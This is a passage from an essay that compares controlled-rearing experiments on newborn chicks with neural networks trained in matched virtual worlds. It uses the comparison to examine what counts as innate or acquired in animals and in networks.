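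Researchers can also match two networks in everything except the training examples under test, as Dai's team did. Animals with the same genes still differ because of chance events in development, so an experimenter with a few deprived animals has to separate the effect of the deprivation from ordinary variation.

The most important advantage of studying networks is that researchers can change the learner, as McCoy's team did by comparing networks of different designs. An ethologist who wants a second kind of learner usually has to use another species, which differs from the first in many other ways.

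### Chicks and networks in the same room

The laboratory of Justin and Samantha Wood at Indiana University raises chicks and networks in matching visual worlds. The chicks in its first comparison came from an experiment that Justin Wood published in 2013. He hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one in a white chamber with a screen at either end. For a week, the only object a chick saw was a virtual one that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Chicks imprint on the first thing they see, meaning that they become attached to it and try to stay near it. In the second week, Wood showed the familiar object on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other, from 12 ranges of viewpoint, 11 of them new. *Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that the chicks chose correctly 79 percent of the time from the familiar viewpoint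 and 69 percent from new ones.

Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chamber in a video game engine. A simulated agent moved around it, turning its head, and recorded up to 80,000 pictures. The team trained networks on these pictures without labels. Some networks learned to match altered versions of the same picture, and others learned to give similar representations to pictures taken within about 300 milliseconds of each other. The team then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on its activations to tell the two objects apart. They trained the classifier on 11 ranges of viewpoint and tested it on the twelfth.

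Convolutional networks trained with five different methods scored between 68.5 and 82.6 percent. Transformers, which lack convolution's built-in assumptions about images, also learned the task. Training on video from cameras worn by adults in ordinary surroundings gave broadly similar results, better for some networks and worse for others. Removing nearly everything except one object from the visual world therefore did little harm to this ability.

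However, these scores are not directly comparable with the chicks'. The classifier used labelled pictures of both objects from many viewpoints, while each chick had seen one object from one viewpoint, without labels. An untrained 34-layer network scored 76.1 percent with the same kind of classifier, higher than the chicks' score on new views, so a high score alone is not evidence that the network learned anything in the chamber. The clearest evidence of learning comes from a small four-layer network, whose score rose from 52.5 percent before training to 77.2 percent after.

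Pandey and colleagues also ran a fairer test, in which neither the network nor the part added to it saw the second object or any labels before the test. They trained the added part to rebuild pictures of the first object, then measured its error on pictures of both. The error was reliably smaller for the familiar object in the convolutional network and in three of four transformers, but with about 4,800 test pictures, even a small difference is reliable. From the reported statistics, the difference in the convolutional network is about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the familiar object would have the smaller error in about 57 percent of random pairs showing one picture of each object. Chicks did better, though they had 20 minutes to look.

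The amount of experience is also hard to compare. The team estimates that an animal takes in about ten images a second, or three million in its first week if it sleeps half the time. At that rate, 80,000 pictures equal only a few hours of life. But the networks went through the pictures 100 times during training, for a total of eight million presentations. They therefore needed less variety than a chick gets, but not necessarily less total exposure.

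Besides average scores, the team compared which viewpoints were hard for the chicks and the networks. For nearly all the networks that used time as a learning signal, the pattern of difficulty matched the average chick's about as closely as individual chicks' patterns did. This is better evidence that chicks and networks see in a similar way than similar average scores would be, but some views may be hard for any visual system. Repeating the comparison with untrained networks would show how much of the match depends on learning.

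Failures that networks share with animals would also be informative. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes three experiments in which chicks learned to recognise objects with surfaces but failed to recognise line drawings of the same objects. A network that learned equally well from both would be a poor model of a chick, even if it scored highly.

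In 2013 Wood concluded that the newborn brain has powerful inborn machinery for recognising objects. The 2024 paper withdraws this conclusion because the task turned out to be learnable from the chick's own visual experience. It proposes that the inborn feature is instead a general ability to learn from changes over time. The withdrawal seems justified, since the original argument assumed that a single object in a white room offers too little to learn from. The new proposal needs more evidence, because the networks show only that a chick could learn this way.

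### The same views, but a different network

*Computational origins of shape perception* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2025), from the same laboratory, varied both the views and the learner to study whether networks group unfamiliar objects by shape or colour. Chicks raised with a single object group by shape, whereas untrained transformers group by colour.

The researchers again trained networks on pictures from a simulated chamber, and then restricted the views in several ways. In one version the agent kept its head still. In others it jumped from place to place without seeing anything on the way, or could jump only along a line, so that it never saw the object from both different distances and different sides. In the last version the researchers shuffled the pictures. They trained transformers and convolutional networks with the same objective, which rewarded similar representations for neighbouring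 moments:

| Training views | Transformers | Convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Free movement around the chamber | Shape | Shape |
| Restricted head or body movement | Mostly colour, or only partly shape | Shape |
| Same pictures in random order | Colour | Colour |

The smallest transformers didn't learn to group by shape even with free movement. For the others, the table shows that architecture matters only when views are restricted. Both designs succeed with rich views and fail with shuffled ones. McCoy's networks similarly differed only on ambiguous questions. A convolutional network reuses its filters across the whole picture, so it needs fewer examples to learn that a shape stays the same when it moves.

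One size of transformer unexpectedly succeeded when the agent saw the object from only one distance, so the team trained ten more copies. Four of them learned to group by shape, compared with nine of ten in the free-movement condition. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so some doubt remains even with ten copies per condition, and animal experiments often have fewer subjects than that.

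The transformers in this experiment had some help that a chick doesn't get. During training, the software randomly blurred, cropped and flipped the pictures, turned some grey and changed the colours of others. When the researchers tested these alterations one at a time on video from adults' cameras, only the two that affect colour produced grouping by shape. Without any alterations, the transformers continued to group by colour. This makes sense, because a network trained to treat a red object and its grey copy as the same thing learns to rely less on colour. Pandey and colleagues call the transformer a generic learner with no built-in knowledge of shape. That may be true of the architecture, but the training procedure strongly favoured grouping by shape.

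They then replaced the alterations with an artificial eye that sees colour only in a small central region, roughly as human eyes do. The larger transformers again learned to group by shape, but not when the colour region was expanded. This eye is a more natural source for the hint, but the result can't be assumed to apply to chicks, whose eyes have mostly colour receptors. The structure is also still built in, but it is now in the eye, which is a product of evolution. Samantha Wood (2026), in *Using digital twins to probe the origins of intelligence*, accepts a similar view when she attributes perceptual abilities to general-purpose networks coupled with specialised bodies.

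Most of these networks learned passively from another agent's recordings, whereas a chick chooses where to look. The match is closer in *A newborn embodied Turing test for view-invariant object recognition* (2023) and *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation Across Animals*, where researchers raise artificial agents in virtual copies of the chicks' chambers and give them the same tests. But the researchers still have to give the agent a reason to approach the object, while a chick imprints without any instruction. A network could therefore account for how the chick recognises its object without explaining why the chick wants to be near it.

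### Thousands of examples that chicks ignored

Networks generally come to reflect whatever regularities their training rewards, but chicks don't always do this. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised four chicks in a virtual world where an object that went behind one screen always reappeared from behind the other. They raised four more in a normal world, where the object reappeared from behind the screen it had gone behind. Both worlds were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events over four days.

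In the test, the object went behind a screen and stayed hidden. All eight chicks spent more of the next minute near that screen, including the four that had never seen the object reappear there. Giving those four chicks contrary evidence was a stronger test than depriving them of evidence. Misra and Mahowald used the same idea when they trained networks on phrases like "five beautiful a days".

Wood and colleagues conclude that chicks have a built-in expectation that objects continue to exist and move along connected paths. A simpler explanation is that a chick waits where it last saw its companion. Chicks in their first experiment did more than this. When a screen moved in front of the companion and carried it off to one side, seven of eight chicks went to the correct screen. But those chicks had grown up without seeing any hiding events. The chicks from the teleporting world took only the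 easier test, so we don't know whether their expectation was more than a tendency to wait.

Experience can also weaken the expectation, since chicks raised with objects that visibly jump about do worse on such tests. Networks trained in the teleporting world would be a useful comparison. If such a network came to expect the object behind the opposite screen, it would lack something that limits what chicks learn, such as an early period after which part of the brain stops changing.

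### Does a random network inherit anything?

In his later work, Lorenz used "inherited information" to mean a fit with the environment that natural selection had produced. A stickleback's response to a red belly fits its environment because its rivals have red bellies. If the fish didn't learn this response, natural selection must have favoured ancestors that responded in the same way.

Random weights were not selected for their fit to anything, so by Lorenz's standard the face-selective units in Baek's untrained networks contain no inherited information about faces, any more than the horn-selective units contain information about horns.

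The architecture does have a history, though. Engineers kept convolution because it worked on images, and the transformer's attention because it worked on text. Convolution assumes that a pattern means much the same wherever it appears, which is true of photographs but not of a page of accounts, where a digit's value depends on its column. This assumption is information about the environment in nearly Lorenz's sense, except that people did the selecting. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued for innate machinery, made a similar point about AlphaZero. The system is known for learning Go and chess only by playing against itself, but its designers had given it the rules and a method for searching through possible moves.

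Designers can add very little information in this way. Choosing the best of 1,000 designs supplies at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits. But a few bits can have large effects. Sharing filters across positions takes only a line or two of code, and in AlexNet's fifth layer it forces 169 units at a time to respond to the same pattern.

Deep networks that classify photographs were not selected for their ability to detect faces, so their face units are at most a by-product of selection for something else. Researchers have come closer to selecting for the feature itself in work on grid cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal passes through places arranged in a triangular grid. Several teams reported that networks developed similar units when trained on path integration, which means tracking one's position by adding up one's movements. In 2022, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues trained such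 networks with many different settings. Most learned the task, but they developed grid-like units only when the researchers made particular choices, such as how to encode the correct position.

*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories of grid cells, gives the same warning about networks trained on a task. Any choice of architecture, training or regularisation (penalties that keep a network simple) may have caused the pattern, and it is hard to test them all. If a feature appears in 1 percent of settings and researchers try 300, the chance that at least one network shows it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. Someone who saw only that network could wrongly think the feature emerged by itself.

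Grid-cell models still have value. According to the review, path integration is part of the explanation for grid cells. Cells that each fire at several irregular places represent location more efficiently than grid cells do, but grid cells are the most efficient code that also supports path integration. Different teams have reached this view using different mathematical assumptions, so it is less likely to result from one arbitrary choice. Researchers who use a network to explain a feature should likewise report how many settings produced the feature and how many did not.

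### A matter of degree

Lorenz's standard requires a history of selection, but the definition Northcott and Piccinini propose in *Conceived This Way* does not. They define a trait as innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it, and acquired to the degree that outside factors do. For animals that reproduce sexually, the origin is conception, and the inside factors include the genes and the rest of the fertilised egg.

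To measure the contribution of inside factors, they compare the trait T with what it would have been if those factors had been different and the environment E the same:

contribution = T(inside factors, E) − T(other inside factors, E)

If you are 2 metres tall and would have been 1.8 metres with a friend's inherited factors and your own diet, your inherited factors contributed 0.2 metres relative to your friend's. Relative to another friend's, they might have contributed nothing. The contributions of inheritance and diet needn't add up to 2 metres. Koffka made the same point about the battery and the wire. Northcott and Piccinini accept this but deny that it is a problem, because each comparison has a definite answer once we say what we are comparing.

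Animals seldom allow such a comparison, but networks do. These are scores from the chick chamber for convolutional networks with 10 and 34 layers, in percent, before and after training with SimCLR, one of the methods that match altered versions of a picture:

| | Untrained | Trained | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 layers | 60.1 | 88.9 | 28.8 |
| 34 layers | 76.1 | 80.3 | 4.2 |
| Effect of the extra layers | +16.0 | −8.6 | |

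The extra layers help an untrained network and harm a trained one, so their contribution depends on whether the network has been trained. We can call the score more innate in the deeper network because training changes it less. The scores still depend on the labelled classifier, so they show what information is available in the activations, not whether or how the network uses it.

Whether we should call an animal's trait innate also depends on what we compare the animal with. One species of cowbird sings its own kind of song without hearing its parents, but the dialect depends on how local females respond. Inheritance therefore explains why the bird doesn't sing like another species, while the females' responses explain why it has this dialect. *Nativism Meets the Causal Revolution*, a short essay by Piccinini, adds that the distinction is worth keeping for a practical reason, because we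 can use it to work out where and when to intervene if we want to change a trait.

Unlike Lorenz's account, this one classifies Baek's face units as innate, along with the horn units, because they were present before training. Neither kind needs to be useful or to have a history of selection to count as innate. Both classifications are reasonable, but they depend on different meanings of "innate", so a researcher who calls a network's feature innate should say which one they mean.

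### When does a network begin?

The graded account needs a moment of origin and a boundary between inside and outside factors. For a network trained from scratch, the natural origin is the random initialization of its weights. The architecture and initial weights are then inside factors, and the data are outside. The optimizer and the objective are harder to classify, because the rules by which connections change are part of an animal's cells, whereas in a network they belong to a separate program that the researcher can replace at any time. Counting them as part of the learner makes the comparison with animals fairer, but this is a choice we make rather than a property we can observe in the network.

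In McCoy's experiments, changing the random seed altered both the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The starting weights are internal to the network, but the order of the examples is part of its environment, so the wide range of scores between seeds can't be called wholly innate or wholly acquired.

When a network learns from one corpus and then another, what counts as innate depends on which stage is taken as the starting point. Northcott and Piccinini's definition allows either choice, since it can start from birth or any other chosen time. Relative to the second stage, everything the network learned in the first is innate. Several researchers have used this first stage, called pretraining, as a substitute for evolution. Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky (2023) trained networks on artificial strings before English, and found that strings in which pairs of matching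 symbols cross one another helped more than strings in which the pairs are nested. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen (2023) found that networks acquired a preference for grammatical structure from much less text if they first trained on speech to children instead of Wikipedia or web pages. A bias that looks built in during the second stage can therefore come entirely from the first corpus, and nobody can detect this by examining only the second.

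One weakness of pretraining as a model of evolution is that it passes on every weight, whereas an animal doesn't inherit its parents' connections. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador has pointed out that a genome is far too small to list the wiring of a large brain. The human genome holds roughly six billion bits, while the brain has trillions of connections, so genes can specify only rules for building it. He thinks this bottleneck favours simple rules that work in many situations. He also argues that many animals do too much too soon after birth to have learned it all, and that innate wiring explains more of their behaviour than learning does.

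Pretraining is closer to an older theory of instinct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin thought that habits sometimes become hereditary, and his follower George Romanes distinguished primary instincts, which come from natural selection, from secondary ones, which began as an ancestor's habits. August Weismann later argued that nothing an animal's body acquires can enter its hereditary material. He seems to have been right about habits, but a pretrained network does start with habits that an earlier learner acquired.

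The origin of a trait is clearer in some artificial agents. *Machine Zygote* (2026) describes agents that inherit from two parents and develop a controller before any learning. The controller then stays fixed during a test that measures traits such as average speed and a tendency to turn left or right. Because the agents don't learn during the test, differences between newborns in the same surroundings can come only from inheritance and development.

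### Training data that an animal makes itself

A newly hatched chick isn't at its starting point either, because its brain has already been active for some time. Before birth or hatching, waves of activity spread across the retina without any light. Neighbouring cells become active together, much as they would if objects were moving smoothly across the field of view. Even an animal raised in darkness has had this experience.

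In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026), Pandey, Wood and Wood simulated such waves using settings for chicks and trained transformers of three sizes, with three seeds for each, on up to 160,000 frames. After training, the networks had three properties of newborn visual systems that they had lacked before: early layers responded to the orientation of lines, later layers grouped objects by shape, and each layer drew on a wider area of the picture than the one before. When the researchers scrambled the order of the frames, none of these properties developed.

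The change from colour to shape is the least convincing of the three. Waves of activity have no colours of their own, so a network trained on them may learn to ignore colour without learning much about objects. Scrambling is also a harsh control for this learner, because its objective rewards it for connecting frames that are neighbours in time, and in random order those frames are unrelated. The failure shows that these networks needed the right order, but other learners may not. Pandey and colleagues cite earlier work in which simpler methods learned to detect oriented edges from static pictures of waves.

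They argue that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system. The experiment does show that a learner can acquire this organisation without having it built in. But the learner still needs the waves, which a developing retina produces without outside instruction. The waves resemble the "innate schoolmarm" that Lorenz proposed for learning in the egg. On Northcott and Piccinini's account too, much of what the animal learns from the waves could count as innate, because it comes from factors that were inside the animal from the start.

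The same lesson counts as acquired in the network, because the researchers supplied it from outside. Even if the network and the chick went through the same training and ended with the same organisation, we would still have to describe the origin of that organisation differently for each.

### What carries over

Inferring from a network to an animal is soundest when the network refutes a claim that something cannot be learned. If a scientist argues that chicks must have innate object recognition because one object in a white room teaches too little, a network that learns to recognize objects from the same room removes this reason for thinking the ability is innate. The network doesn't have to resemble a chick, but it must start without object recognition, which is why its architecture, objective and image alterations need careful inspection.

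Researchers have to test predictions on chicks before they can conclude that chicks learn this way. The two architectures in the shape experiment lead to different predictions. Chicks that see an object from only one distance should often fail to group by shape if they learn as the transformers did, but should succeed if they resemble the convolutional networks. A narrow perch might restrict the chicks' movement enough to test this, though it could also deprive them of exercise or something else they need.

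A network's failure supports much weaker conclusions than a success does, because animals may have help that the network lacks. According to Queen Mary University of London's summary of a 2026 paper, turtles, chicks and other animals that move about soon after birth start with many biases, which interact and vary in strength. Some are weak and easily changed by experience. If a network without these biases can't learn something that a chick learns in a day, it could be missing any one of them, a better learning rule or the chick's control over what it sees.

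Untrained networks also give biologists a reason to be cautious about interpreting what they find in newborns. Scientific American's *‘Mind-blowing’ baby chick study challenges a theory of how humans evolved language* reports that chicks in their first hours associate certain sounds with certain shapes, as people do when they match "bouba" with a rounded shape and "kiki" with a spiky one. The chicks had no opportunity to learn this after hatching, so the article suggests that it may be an ancient innate bias. That may well be right, but a bias can be present from the start without having a purpose. Networks with random weights respond more strongly to some pictures than to others, even though they were never selected to do so. To show that natural selection favoured the chicks' bias, biologists would need evidence that it helps chicks or that it varies between species in a way that fits how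 they live.

Animal experiments are a better guide to what might go wrong in a rearing study than to what a network will do. Gottlieb's experiments with ducklings are a reason to look for indirect evidence that nobody thought to remove, and those with monkeys raised without seeing faces are a reason to measure a feature in more than one way. But even if chicks have an innate expectation about objects, a network may not need one built in, because it may learn the same expectation from data that no chick ever sees.
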